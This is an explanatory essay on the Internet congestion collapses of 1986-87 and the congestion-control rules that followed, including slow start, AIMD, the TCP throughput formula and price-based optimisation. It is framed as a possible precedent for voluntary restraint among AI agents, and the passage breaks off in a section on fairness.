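# Internet congestion collapse and voluntary congestion control, as a precedent for AI agents

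## How senders share an Internet link, and how sharing collapsed in 1986

Congestion control means that computers on the Internet lower their sending rate when the links between them fill up. Almost all of it takes place in the sending computers. In 1987 and 1988, after parts of the network had several times come close to a standstill, programmers worked out the rules now in general use. Most senders followed them, although nothing in the network then forced them to.

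AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Like other Internet senders, they send requests over shared links to shared servers, and an agent's owner may gain if the agent takes more than its share. Whether the Internet is a useful precedent for restraint among AI agents depends first on what failed in 1986.

### Packets, queues and timers

The Internet moves data in packets, small blocks that each carry the address of their destination. A router (engineers in the 1980s said "gateway") joins two or more links. It reads the address on each arriving packet and puts the packet in a queue for the next link. When packets arrive faster than the link can carry them, the queue grows and every packet in it waits longer. The router has limited memory for the queue, and when that memory is full, it discards packets.

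The computers at the two ends, the hosts, are responsible for replacing lost packets. Most hosts use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which numbers the data so that the receiver can put it in order and notice gaps. The receiver returns an acknowledgement for what has arrived. The sender keeps a copy of the data until the acknowledgement comes back, and sends the data again if a retransmission timer expires first. The timer can expire even if the packet wasn't lost, because the packet may still be in a long queue or its acknowledgement may still be on its way.

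The round-trip time is the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement. A sender that waited one round trip after every packet would leave the path idle most of the time, so TCP allows it a window, which is the amount of unacknowledged data it may have outstanding. The right window size depends on the path's bandwidth-delay product, its capacity times its round-trip time, which is the amount of data that keeps the path full without a queue. A 56 kbit/s path with a round-trip time of half a second holds 28,000 bits, or about six packets of 552 bytes. Any data the sender has outstanding beyond that waits in a queue.

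According to *Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000), the first TCP specification used a window to keep a fast sender from overflowing the receiver's memory, but had no rule for adjusting the window when the network was congested. The sender had no information about how much data the links to the receiver could carry.

A flow is one stream of packets between two programs, such as a single TCP connection. The bottleneck on a path is the link whose capacity limits the flows that cross it.

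Routers could in principle have done more. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, a newsletter article by a co-author of a book on the subject, contrasts the Internet with ATM, a rival technology that required a computer to request capacity before sending. The Internet's designers wanted to join many different kinds of networks and could not assume that all of them could handle such requests. Hosts therefore had to avoid overload using only what they could learn by sending packets and observing whether and when they arrived.

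Each host sets its own rate, so the result for everyone depends on many separate choices. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant can gain by changing only its own. The price of anarchy is the best achievable total benefit divided by the total benefit at the worst Nash equilibrium. A value of 1 means selfish choices lose none of the best achievable benefit, and a value of 10 means they can lose nine tenths of it.

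### Busy links and collapsed links

Congestion by itself is ordinary and often harmless. If ten flows share a link and each wants more than a tenth of it, the queue is long, the router drops some packets, and each user finds the network slow. But the link still spends nearly all its time carrying data that somebody receives and needs.

Congestion collapse is a lasting state in which a network carries heavy load but delivers little useful data. Floyd's informal test is whether more load results in less useful work. An engineer who measures only how busy a link is may be unable to tell collapse from ordinary congestion, because the difference lies in what the packets contain.

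Writers use the term "congestion collapse" in different ways. Welzl (2004), in *Global congestion collapse*, a message to a mailing list on Internet history, noted that the original description was of a stable state that a network reaches through needless retransmission, while the more common usage covers any case in which total throughput falls as traffic rises. Floyd calls collapse caused by needless retransmission "classical" and distinguishes it from collapse in which packets use up capacity on one link before a later router drops them. The events of 1986 were at least largely of the classical kind.

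### Nagle's account of 1984

John Nagle coined the term "congestion collapse" in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (1984), almost three years before the 1986 collapse. He worked at Ford Aerospace, which with its parent company ran what he described as the only private long-haul network then using the Internet's protocols. The network's links ranged from 1,200 to 10,000,000 bits per second. Ford could not afford spare capacity on the long-distance lines, and packets often took several seconds to cross. Nagle therefore met problems that most of the Internet had not yet seen.

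His account begins with a healthy network under load. Queues lengthen, the round-trip time rises and more packets are in transit, which is normal as long as only one copy of each packet exists. Then a new bulk transfer starts and fills a large window at once, and the round-trip time jumps faster than the other hosts can update their measurements of it. TCP hosts lengthen their timers after each failed attempt, but only up to a limit. Once the round-trip time exceeds that limit, a host begins to send more and more copies of packets that are still waiting in a queue.

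The copies join the same queues and lengthen the delay that produced them. Eventually the routers' buffers fill and they must drop packets. The packets that get through now take the maximum delay, so the timers keep expiring early. Hosts send each packet several times, and in the end some copy of it arrives.

Nagle also claimed that this condition is stable if the routers are fair in choosing which packets to drop. Just enough packets get through to keep the connections alive and supplied with new data, and the hosts keep sending that data several times. Throughput settles at a small fraction of normal, and some connections may break because the hosts give up. Nagle reported that his group had deliberately pushed Ford's network into this state and watched it persist, but the memo contains no measurements from that experiment.

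On this account, adding memory to routers makes the problem worse. A larger buffer delays the first dropped packet, but by then the round-trip time is longer and duplicates make up a larger share of the queue.

According to Nagle, nobody had noticed the problem on the ARPANET, the Defense Department's research network and at the time the Internet's backbone, because it had plenty of spare capacity. Its switches (IMPs, later PSNs) could also hold back a host that had too many packets outstanding. Neither protection covered traffic that entered through a gateway from another network, and the Internet was adding such networks quickly.

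A single faulty host could congest a network. In late 1983, a TCP bug caused a computer on the ARPANET to resend one packet as fast as the network would accept it. The packets went through the gateway to Ford's network, which had more capacity on the ARPANET side than on Ford's side. Almost nothing else got through for several hours, until the host crashed. The gateway had sent Source Quench messages, the standard request to slow down, but the host ignored them.

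Nagle offered two remedies for hosts. The first dealt with people typing over a remote connection, where each character travelled in a 41-byte packet with a 40-byte header. He had the sender hold new data while any earlier data remained unacknowledged. On a path with a five-second round trip and five keystrokes a second, the 25 characters then went out in two packets, and overhead fell from 4,000% to 320%. His second remedy was for TCP to obey Source Quench messages. When one of Ford's hosts received one, it behaved as though the window were zero until ten acknowledgements had come back. Both changes worked on a network whose owner controlled the software of every host, but the faulty machine of 1983 was outside that network.

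### A worked example

Suppose ten hosts send through one router onto a 56 kbit/s link, the speed of an ARPANET line. Each packet contains 512 bytes of data and a 40-byte header, or 4,416 bits in total, so the link carries 12.7 packets a second, or 51.9 kbit/s of user data. Each host has a window of eight packets and sends the whole window at once. This puts 80 packets in the queue, and the last one will wait 6.3 seconds.

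Suppose every host resends a packet that hasn't been acknowledged within two seconds, and travel time is negligible. In those two seconds, the link carries 25 of the 80 queued packets, and their acknowledgements allow the hosts to send 25 new ones. The timers for the other 55 expire, so the hosts send 55 copies. The router has lost no packets, but its queue has grown from 80 to 135 and the wait from 6.3 to 10.6 seconds, while the timers still expire after two.

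With a wait of about ten seconds, a host sends a packet at the start and again after two, four, six and eight seconds, which makes five transmissions before the first acknowledgement can return. If each packet crosses the bottleneck *k* times on average, then

useful throughput = 51.9 / *k* kbit/s

The link stays fully busy, but the users together receive only 26.0 kbit/s at *k* = 2 and 10.4 kbit/s at *k* = 5, or about 1 kbit/s per host instead of the 5.2 each could have had.

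Real hosts did somewhat better than this because they lengthened their timers between attempts. A finite queue also helps a little, because copies that the router discards before the bottleneck don't use any of its capacity. But real hosts did sometimes send the same data five times. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Van Jacobson (1988) published a recording of a transfer between two Sun workstations over a 230.4 kbit/s link. Retransmissions took up all but 35% of the 20 kilobytes a second available to the connection. The sender transmitted almost everything at least twice, and one stretch of about four kilobytes five times.

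### A switch that never runs out of memory

Most engineers at the time treated congestion as a shortage of buffer space. Nagle (1985), in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, tested that view by considering switches with unlimited memory that send packets in order of arrival. He proved that a network of such switches delivers nothing under overload.

The proof relies on the time-to-live field that each packet carried. The field was set to 15 seconds by default, and every switch reduced it by the time the packet had spent there, and by at least 1. A switch discarded any packet whose field had reached zero. If packets arrive at the first switch faster than they can leave, the queue grows until the wait is as long as a packet's lifetime. From then on, every packet that reaches the head of the queue has expired or is about to, and the switch discards the expired ones and forwards the rest.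 As long as the switch sends more than one packet per second, neighbouring packets in the queue differ by at most 1 in their remaining life, so every packet it forwards has exactly 1 left. The second switch must subtract at least 1, which leaves zero, so it discards every packet the first switch forwards.

The first link therefore runs at full capacity but carries only packets that the next switch will discard. This result requires at least two switches. It also requires first-in-first-out service, because a switch that served fresh packets ahead of old ones would let some through. The memory needed to count as "unlimited" is modest. A switch with four 56 kbit/s links can receive at most 420 kilobytes (4 × 56,000 × 15 bits) in the 15 seconds before the oldest packet expires, so a switch with that much memory would never drop a packet for lack of space.

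Nagle also tested this by connecting an Ethernet to a 9,600-baud line through a small computer with several megabytes of memory. The queue reached 916 packets, but the TCP connection supplying them gave up because of the delay before the queue was long enough for packets to expire. He took this as evidence that the phenomenon occurs in practice, though the experiment did not reach the state he had predicted. His proof no longer describes real equipment exactly, because it assumes that senders keep to a fixed rate and routers today generally use the time-to-live field to count hops, not seconds. Its lasting point is that more memory cannot solve the problem when packets keep arriving faster than they leave. Some senders have to send less, and Nagle compared the hosts to herders on a common pasture, each of whom does better by taking more.

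### October 1986

In October 1986 the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley fell from 32 kbit/s to 40 bit/s. The two sites are 400 yards apart, and the path between them ran over three hops of the ARPANET. Jacobson, who worked at the laboratory, described the drop as a factor of a thousand (the exact ratio is 800). At 40 bit/s, a 552-byte packet takes almost two minutes to send.

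*Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, a later account on the website of ESnet, the Energy Department's research network, gives the reduced rate as 320 bits per second and adds that mail that used to arrive in minutes took a day. Since 320 is eight times Jacobson's 40, someone may have confused bits with bytes. Jacobson's figure is the better one to use because he investigated the drop himself and published within two years.

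Duplicates alone cannot explain an 800-fold drop in throughput, because each packet would have had to cross the bottleneck 800 times. The figure is for one path, which other people's traffic shared, and a sender can also lose most of its throughput by sitting idle. Jacobson described how this happens at an April 1987 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the Internet's standards (Gross, 1987, *Proceedings of the April 22-24, 1987 Internet Engineering Task Force*). A host sends a whole window of data, then waits for acknowledgements. A router along the way drops a packet or two from the middle of the window. The host's timer expires, and it sends another burst. The host is idle for long periods and sends most of its data several times. Jacobson called this behaviour stable, as Nagle had.

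The trouble had begun before October. In *Congestion in the Arpanet* (1986), Dennis Perry, an official at the Defense Department's research agency, circulated a memo that Jeff Mayersohn of BBN, the firm that ran the ARPANET, had written on 30 September. Mayersohn reported that for a month many of the network's switches had been signalling congestion and complaints from users had been increasing. Average traffic between switches had grown from 140 kbit/s in June 1985 to 230 kbit/s in March 1986, while the network's layout had barely changed since 1984. About 60% of the traffic came from 100 of the 2,596 pairs of hosts that communicated. And 86% of all traffic entered or left through a gateway, where Nagle had located the danger.

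BBN's model, which assumed 50% more traffic than June's peak hour, put the busiest link at 75% of capacity. Jacobson attributed collapse at such loads to delay, which becomes erratic well before a link is full. At 75% load, the round-trip time should be expected to vary by a factor of sixteen, but the timer suggested in the TCP specification could cope with loads of at most 30%. Above that level, hosts responded to any rise in load by resending packets that were merely late. Mayersohn briefly mentioned the same suspicion. Four of his eight recommendations were to add capacity in links and switches, and one was for a software release that changed TCP's retransmission timers, among other things.

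### The later collapses

Jacobson called the October 1986 collapse the first of a series, but the others are poorly documented. The IETF Performance and Congestion Control Working Group's *Gateway Congestion Control Survey* (1991) describes "several periods of 1986 and 1987" when many widely dispersed sites simultaneously slowed down or lost service for prolonged stretches. Two of these periods can be dated approximately. Craig Partridge (2004), in *Re: Global congestion collapse*, used the proceedings of the April 1987 meeting to date one ARPANET episode to around January 1987. In a message of 11 February 1988, later reposted by Braden (1994) in *Re: Is there a log?*, Jacobson mentioned "last April's collapse", which would be April 1987. These accounts don't give the number of collapses or how long each one lasted, and they give rates before and after only for the October drop.

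They also disagree about the cause. Marianne Gardner of BBN told the April 1987 meeting that the ARPANET's cross-country lines had too little capacity. Congestion on those lines raised delays, the switches responded by recomputing their routes, and the traffic swung back and forth between paths. She announced that "the performance crisis has passed." According to the Working Group, BBN dealt with the collapse by adding link capacity, while Partridge concluded from the same proceedings that BBN had dealt with it by upgrading the switches' software. Either way, the operators resolved the ARPANET's late-1986 crisis before Jacobson's changes to TCP, which he was still proposing at the April meeting, were in general use.

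So the first recovery cannot count as a success for voluntary restraint. It was also brief if Jacobson's date for the second collapse is right, since Gardner declared the crisis over that same month. Traffic was growing fast enough to use up new capacity. Gross's proceedings list 160 connected networks in January 1987 and 211 in April.

Welzl's 2004 question also drew personal recollections. One contributor to the thread had resorted to mailing magnetic tapes to exchange even fairly small files with colleagues, and recalled that things improved rapidly once hosts received new congestion control code. Another message quotes an account of a breakdown on NSFNET, the National Science Foundation's new backbone. In that account, the interfaces between the routers retransmitted data until copies filled every buffer in all six machines and nothing could enter or leave. This was a separate event from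 the one at Berkeley and had a different cause, and the evidence for it is a recollection some years old.

Congestion remained a problem after the series of collapses. The revised version of *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) reported that it was now common to see gateways drop 10% of incoming packets because their buffers had overflowed. Mike Karels maintained the network code of Berkeley Unix, whose TCP ran on many of the hosts concerned. He and Jacobson put much of the blame on the way programmers had implemented the protocols, rather than on the protocols themselves, because the obvious way to write a sender with a window could produce exactly the wrong response to congestion. This diagnosis was hopeful because they could repair the hosts' software without changing any routers.

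## The 1988 repair: senders that slow down on loss

Jacobson and Karels wanted a rule for when a host could safely send another packet. They settled on a principle Jacobson called conservation of packets. Once a connection is running steadily with a full window, the sender puts a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. This keeps the amount of data the connection has in the network constant, so the connection cannot make a queue grow without limit. Jacobson and Karels expected collapse to become the exception if connections obeyed this principle.

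A connection can break the "conservation of packets" rule in three ways. It may never reach a steady state. The sender may put a new packet into the network before an old one has left, as happens when its retransmission timer expires too early. Or the path may not have room for the connection's window, usually because other flows are using the same link. Jacobson and Karels added a remedy for each to Berkeley Unix's TCP.

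### Slow start

A connection that has reached a steady state paces itself. The bottleneck spaces the packets out because it can only forward them at a limited rate, and the acknowledgements come back with the same spacing. If the sender releases one packet for each acknowledgement, it sends at the bottleneck's rate without measuring it.

A new connection has no acknowledgements to pace it, so senders before 1988 transmitted the whole window at once. Jacobson estimated that a host on a 10 Mbit/s Ethernet could send a gateway a burst of eight packets at 200 times the rate of the 56 kbit/s ARPANET line beyond it. Such bursts often set off continuous retransmissions.

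The remedy gives the sender a congestion window, which is its own limit on unacknowledged data, separate from the limit that the receiver sets. The rules are short:

- On starting, or on restarting after a loss, set the congestion window to one packet.
- For each acknowledgement of new data, increase it by one packet.
- Never have more data outstanding than the smaller of the congestion window and the receiver's window.

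The first acknowledgement lets the sender transmit two packets, their acknowledgements let it transmit four, and so on. The window doubles every round trip, so it reaches *W* packets after log₂ *W* round trips. With a half-second round-trip time, it reaches eight packets in a second and a half. Nagle suggested the name "slow start", though the method is slow only compared with sending everything immediately. Raj Jain of Digital Equipment Corporation had described a similar scheme some months earlier, and Jacobson said he should have known about it.

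Jacobson tested slow start on the transfer between two Sun workstations whose useful throughput had been 7 of an available 20 kilobytes a second. The window was 32 packets, slightly more than the 30 that the bottleneck gateway could store. He repeated the transfer at the same time of day, with the same machines, path, buffers and window size, but with slow start in the sender. The new sender retransmitted nothing and averaged 16 kilobytes a second over ten seconds. The shortfall came entirely from the two seconds the window took to open, so the average over a minute would have been about 19. The old sender would have stayed at 7 however long the transfer lasted. The comparison uses only one trace of each kind, but the difference is large and the traces show its cause.

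### A timer that follows the variation in delay

The retransmission timer has to be long enough for the delays that occur. The original TCP specification suggested keeping a running average of the round-trip time and waiting twice that average before retransmitting. Each update gave the old average a weight of nine tenths and the new measurement one tenth. The fixed factor of two was too small for busy networks, where delay varies more.

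Jacobson and Karels had the sender track the variation too. Let *A* be the average round-trip time, *D* the average size of the deviations from it, and *M* a new measurement. Then:

- error = *M* − *A*
- *A* ← *A* + error / 8
- *D* ← *D* + (|error| − *D*) / 4
- timeout = *A* + 4*D*

They used the mean deviation rather than the standard deviation because a computer can work it out without multiplying or taking square roots.

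Suppose the average is 1.0 second and the deviation 0.2, so that the old timer waits 2.0 seconds and the new one 1.8. The next packet takes 1.7 seconds. The old average rises to 1.07 and its timeout to 2.14 seconds. Under the new rules, *A* rises to 1.09 and *D* to 0.325, which gives a timeout of 2.39 seconds. If the packet after that takes 2.3 seconds, only the old sender transmits a needless copy. On a quiet path, *D* shrinks towards zero and the new timeout falls towards the average, so the sender detects a real loss sooner than it would by waiting twice the average.

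The multiplier was 2 in the version Jacobson presented in August 1988. By November, Jacobson and Karels had changed it to 4 because connections over slow dial-up lines were resending packets needlessly as they started. On such a line, nearly all the delay is the time the packets take to cross it, so the round-trip time can double with each round of slow start. The deviation is then half the latest round-trip time *R*, so the timeout *A* + 2*D* is 2*R*, exactly what the next round will take, whereas a multiplier of 4 makes the timeout 3*R*.

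If the copy is lost as well, the sender multiplies its wait by a constant factor (in practice, two) before each further attempt. This is called exponential backoff. Jacobson supported it with an argument from engineering theory, not a proof. He reasoned that a network behaves roughly like a linear system and an unstable linear system grows exponentially, so the damping needs to be exponential too. He conceded that even this does not guarantee stability if the number of users is unlimited.

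### Congestion avoidance

With a good timer, a timeout nearly always means that the network has lost a packet. On most paths at the time, well under 1% of packets were lost to damage in transit, so a loss probably meant that a queue had overflowed. Jacobson and Karels therefore used loss as the signal for senders to slow down.

Jacobson and Karels took the rule for adjusting a sender's window from a scheme that Jain, K. K. Ramakrishnan and Dah-Ming Chiu had designed at Digital. Jacobson heard Jain present it at the April 1987 IETF meeting and wrote that he and Karels had copied it. In Digital's scheme, routers set a bit in passing packets when load was too high. Senders cut their windows by a fraction when they saw the bit and otherwise raised them by a constant amount. This required a new bit in the packet header and changes to every router. Every existing network already dropped packets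 when its queues were full, so the TCP version, which used loss as the signal, could work as soon as hosts changed their software.

The policy is additive increase, multiplicative decrease, or AIMD. For a congestion window *W*:

- after a round trip without loss, *W* ← *W* + 1 packet;
- after a loss, *W* ← *W* / 2.

Senders cut the window by a fraction because the queue in a congested network can grow exponentially. Each interval's load includes a fraction left over from the interval before, plus any retransmissions this leftover traffic caused. Senders have to reduce their traffic at least as fast as the queue grows. Raising the window by a fraction would be a mistake, according to Jacobson, because exponential growth soon overshoots, whatever its rate, and a network is easy to saturate and slow to recover.

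He halved the window, where Digital's scheme cut it to seven eighths, and called his reasons "handwaving". For a sender still in slow start, half the current window is known to have got through, because that much was sent one round trip earlier. On a lightly used network, a loss usually means that one new sender has arrived and taken half the bandwidth. He also thought the increase of one packet was almost certainly too large.

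The 1988 code combined AIMD with slow start. After a timeout with 16 packets outstanding, the sender records a threshold of 8 and drops its congestion window to 1. It doubles the window each round trip until it reaches 8 after three round trips, then adds one packet per round trip. The window is back at 16 after eleven round trips in total. Later versions of TCP detect most losses from repeated acknowledgements instead of waiting for the timer, and then halve the window without going back to one packet.

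### Four transfers over one link

To test congestion avoidance, Jacobson and Karels had four machines at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory each send a megabyte to a different machine at UC Berkeley. The transfers started three seconds apart and shared a 230.4 kbit/s microwave link, whose queue held 50 packets. Each connection had a window of 32 packets, so any two could overflow the queue. Jacobson and Karels chose these conditions to provoke congestion, but windows and buffers common at the time could produce the same overload.

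| | Without congestion avoidance | With congestion avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 11,000 | 8,281 |
| Retransmissions | 4,000 | 89 |
| Useful throughput of the four transfers (kilobytes a second) | 8, 5, 5 and 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5 |
| Link capacity not delivering new data (kilobytes a second, of 25) | about 6 | about 0 |

Four megabytes is 8,192 packets of this size, so the new senders transmitted almost no unnecessary packets. The old senders transmitted 25% more than the link could carry. If they had retransmitted only the packets that the gateway dropped, useful throughput would not have fallen. Jacobson called such behavior "anti-social but not self-destructive". But they also retransmitted packets that had arrived, and these copies took up about a quarter of the link's capacity. The old rules therefore hurt the people using them, which made it easier to ask hosts to change.

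The new senders did not get equal shares of the link, and Jacobson traced the difference to the receivers. Two of them ran older software that held back acknowledgements until five to seven packets had arrived, so their senders transmitted in bursts and lost 1.8% of their packets, compared with 0.5% for the other two. In each run, either all four senders slowed down on loss or none did, so the test did not show how a single sender that slowed down would fare among others that did not. Jacobson thought only routers could ensure fair shares, and he regarded that as the next step.

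### Why AIMD brings windows together

The 1988 paper did not prove that AIMD divides a link evenly. That analysis is in Chiu and Jain's *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (1989), which considers any number of users sharing one bottleneck. At each step, every user receives the same one-bit signal, "overloaded" or "underloaded", and adjusts its load. Users don't know the link's capacity, how many other users there are or how much the others are sending.

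Suppose two flows have the same round-trip time and both lose packets whenever their windows add up to 40 packets. Flow A starts with a window of 32 packets and flow B with 8. Each loss halves both windows, which then grow by one packet per round trip until they total 40 again, ten round trips later.

| Loss | A and B just before | Gap | A and B just after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 and 8 | 24 | 16 and 4 | 12 |
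| 2 | 26 and 14 | 12 | 13 and 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 23 and 17 | 6 | 11.5 and 8.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.5 and 18.5 | 3 | 10.75 and 9.25 | 1.5 |

Adding the same amount to both windows does not change the gap between them, and halving both windows halves it, so after *n* losses the gap is 1/2ⁿ of its original size. With Digital's factor of seven eighths, halving the gap takes a little over five losses, but in this example losses happen four times as often.

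Now suppose that each flow subtracts five packets on a loss. A and B fall from 32 and 8 to 27 and 3, then grow by five to 32 and 8 again, so the gap stays at 24 packets. If the flows instead grow and cut their windows by multiplication, they go from 32 and 8 to 16 and 4 and back, and A always has four times as much as B. Chiu and Jain proved that if users follow linear rules and know only the congestion signal, convergence to an efficient and equal division requires a purely multiplicative decrease and an increase with an additive part. Among the rules that meet this condition, those with a purely additive increase equalise the shares fastest.

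They measured equality with an index that is 1 when all *n* users have the same share *x* and 1/*n* when one user has everything:

*F* = (Σ*x*)² / (*n* Σ*x*²)

Applied to the Berkeley transfers, the index comes to 0.75 for the old senders and 0.93 for the new ones.

The proof assumes that every user receives the signal and obeys it at the same moment. Chiu and Jain warned that they could not guarantee convergence if the delay or frequency of the feedback differed drastically between users. Real routers with full queues drop one flow's packet and let another's through, and small differences in timing can decide which flow loses a packet. In *The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm*, Mathis, Semke and colleagues (1997) simulated two TCP flows over an 800 kbit/s bottleneck whose delays differed by only 4.9 milliseconds. One flow's packets tended to arrive just after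 a space opened in the queue, and it got 648 kbit/s while the other got 133. When the router dropped packets at random before its queue filled, the rates were 368 and 430 kbit/s. AIMD moves flows towards equal windows only if losses fall on them roughly evenly.

### The throughput formula

The same rules determine how fast a long TCP transfer goes at a given rate of loss. Mathis and colleagues derive this by supposing that losses come at regular intervals. The window climbs to *W* packets, a loss halves it to *W*/2, and it climbs again by one packet per round trip. A cycle therefore lasts *W*/2 round trips. The window averages three quarters of *W*, so the sender transmits 3*W*²/8 packets per cycle and loses one of them. If *p* is the fraction of packets lost, then

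*p* = 8 / (3*W*²), or *W* = √(8 / 3*p*)

Dividing the data sent in a cycle by the time it takes gives

rate = 1.22 × packet size / (RTT × √*p*)

where RTT is the round-trip time and 1.22 is the square root of 3/2. With packets carrying 1,460 bytes, a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds and a loss rate of 1%, the window swings between about 8 and 16 packets, and the rate is 1.43 Mbit/s. To double the rate on the same path, the loss rate would have to fall to a quarter of 1%.

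The constant drops to 0.87 if the receiver acknowledges only every other packet, as most do. The formula also leaves out timeouts, so it overstates throughput when losses are heavy. In simulations with random losses, it fitted well at loss rates below about 1%. Mathis and colleagues also made 100-second transfers to two Internet sites about once an hour for ten days. The constant came out at 0.70 for one site and 0.91 for the other, where the fit was poorer. Brief outages that wiped out a whole window of packets caused some of the mismatch. The formula is a fair guide to long transfers but not much use for short ones, which finish before AIMD has settled.

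Engineers also came to use it as a standard of conduct for programs that don't run TCP, such as those that send live audio and video. Floyd and Fall (1999) call a flow "not TCP-friendly" if over the long term it sends faster than any properly behaved TCP flow would under the same loss rate and round-trip time. With the numbers above, a video program would be TCP-friendly at up to about 1.4 Mbit/s, even if it never halved its rate abruptly, because the standard limits only the average rate and not how the program keeps to it.

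It also carries over TCP's bias against long paths. At equal loss, a flow with ten times the round-trip time gets a tenth of the rate, because it has the same window but takes ten times as long to send it. The bias is stronger when every overflow hits both flows at once, as in Chiu and Jain's model. A flow with half the other's round-trip time then grows its window twice as fast, so it ends up with twice the window and four times the rate.

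Long paths also tend to cross a larger number of congested links. Mathis and colleagues applied the formula to a long flow that shares each of several congested links with a different flow that crosses only that link. For five links with short queues, their result gives the long flow about 5% of each link's capacity, even though every sender follows the rules. The long flow's round-trip time is nine times that of the others, which cuts its rate by a factor of nine, and it meets five times as much loss, which cuts its rate by a further factor of √5.

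Adding one packet per round trip also became too slow on fast paths. A 10 Gbit/s path with a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds holds about 85,600 packets of 1,460 bytes. After a single loss, a standard TCP sender needs 42,800 round trips, or 71 minutes, to fill it again.

CUBIC, long the default in Linux, was designed for such paths. It still treats loss as the signal to slow down, but cuts its window to 70% instead of a half, and its increase depends on the time since the last loss, not on the number of round trips. If *W*max is the window at the last loss, then *t* seconds later the window is

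*W*(*t*) = 0.4 (*t* − *K*)³ + *W*max

where *K* is the time at which it gets back to *W*max. The window rises quickly at first, levels off near the size at which packets were last lost, and then speeds up again to look for new capacity. On the 10 Gbit/s path it recovers in about 40 seconds. Counting in seconds also reduces the bias against long round-trip times. On short or slow paths, where this curve would leave it behind standard TCP, CUBIC instead grows about as fast as standard TCP would. On long, fast paths with little loss it sends considerably more than the formula allows, so the most widely used successor to the 1988 rules isn't always TCP-friendly.

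## Congestion control as an optimisation problem solved by many senders

Chiu and Jain's proof covers a single link. On a network, a flow that crosses five busy links takes capacity from five groups of other users, so it isn't obvious that it should get the same rate as a flow that crosses one. Someone has to define the best division of a network's capacity before asking whether separate senders can reach it.

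Frank Kelly, a mathematician at Cambridge, proposed a definition in 1997. Suppose user *i* gets a benefit, or utility, *U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) from sending at rate *x*ᵢ. Utility rises with the rate, but each further increase adds less than the one before. The best division is the one that solves this problem:

maximise Σ *U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ), where the flows on each link together send no more than its capacity

Solving the problem centrally would require collecting every user's utility function, every route and every link's capacity in one place. Kelly showed that the problem splits into smaller parts that users and links can solve separately. In his version, users decide how much to pay. According to *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion*, a reading list from the Internet research centre ICIR, Kelly's 1997 paper proved that total utility is highest when the network shares its capacity in proportion to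 those payments.

### Prices on links

Give each link a price per unit of rate, and let *q*ᵢ be the sum of the prices on user *i*'s path. A user who had to pay this price would have a net benefit of *U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *q*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. The best rate is the one at which a little more capacity would be worth exactly what it costs:

*U*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) = *q*ᵢ

where *U*ᵢ′ is the slope of the utility function. The user needs only one number from the network, the total price of the path.

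The right prices are zero on links with room to spare and, on full links, just high enough for demand to equal capacity. The rates users choose at these prices maximise total utility. Switching to any other rates the network can carry, at the same prices, wouldn't raise any user's net benefit, so it could raise total utility by at most the increase in total payments. Total payments can't increase, because every link with a price is already full.

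The senders still have to find these rates. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, analysed rules that generalise additive increase and multiplicative decrease. In one of them, a sender's rate changes over time according to

d*x*/d*t* = *κ*(*w* − *xq*)

where *w* is what the user is willing to pay per unit of time and *κ* sets the speed of adjustment. The first term raises the rate steadily, and the second lowers it in proportion to the rate itself. The rate stops changing when *xq* = *w*, which is the best choice for a user with utility *w* log *x*. Kelly and colleagues proved that the whole network settles down, because the senders' adjustments keep increasing a single overall measure until it reaches its maximum.

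Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, had users choose their rates and pay whatever the network charges. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The router at each link adds up the rates of the flows that cross it.
2. It changes the link's price *p* to *p* + *γ*(total rate − capacity), or to zero if the result is negative. The constant *γ* sets the size of the step.
3. Each sender receives the sum of the prices on its path.
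4. Each sender moves to the rate at which *U*′(*x*) equals that sum.

In an example network of two links, each with a capacity of 1, a long flow crosses both links and each link also carries one short flow. If every sender's utility is log *x*, its best rate is 1 divided by the price of its path. With both link prices starting at 1 and *γ* = 0.5, the algorithm runs as follows.

| Round | Price of each link | Each short flow | Long flow | Load on each link |
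|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 1.07 |
| Limit | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Low and Lapsley proved that the rates converge to the best division if *γ* is small enough. Longer paths and more senders on the busiest link require a smaller *γ*. The rates still converge when information is out of date and updates happen at different times, as long as the gaps between updates have an upper limit. The proofs assume that capacities and the set of senders stay fixed, but Low and Lapsley also ran a prototype in which conditions changed slowly.

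### Loss and delay as prices

Internet links don't send prices to senders, but their queues serve much the same purpose, because queue length follows the rule in step 2. A path's queueing delay is the sum of the delays at its links, just as its price is the sum of the link prices. Packet loss works similarly, because routers drop more packets as their queues fill, and small loss rates along a path approximately add up.

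Low (2017), in *Analytical Methods for Network Congestion Control*, worked backwards from existing algorithms to the utility functions they maximise. For standard TCP, the price is the loss rate *q*. His model puts the rate at √2 / (*T*√*q*) packets a second, where *T* is the round-trip time. This is the throughput formula of Mathis and colleagues with a slightly different constant. Solving it for the price gives *q* = 2 / (*T*²*x*²), which must equal *U*′(*x*), so

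*U*(*x*) = −2 / (*T*²*x*)

Since a flow sending at rate *x* takes time 1/*x* to send one unit of data, TCP flows with equal round-trip times share the network in the way that minimises the total time for transfers of equal size. Vegas, a 1994 version of TCP that responds to queueing delay, has the utility function *α* log *x*, where *α* is the number of its packets that it keeps in queues.

These utility functions describe the algorithms and may have little to do with what users want. Under TCP's function, doubling a flow's round-trip time divides its weight by four, though people don't value data less because it comes from farther away. The proof that flows jointly maximise total utility also requires them all to respond to the same kind of congestion signal, so it no longer applies if some respond to loss and others to delay.

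### How much equality to buy

Mo and Walrand put the main ideas of fairness into one family of utility functions, which Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2025), in *Contracts*, use to compare algorithms:

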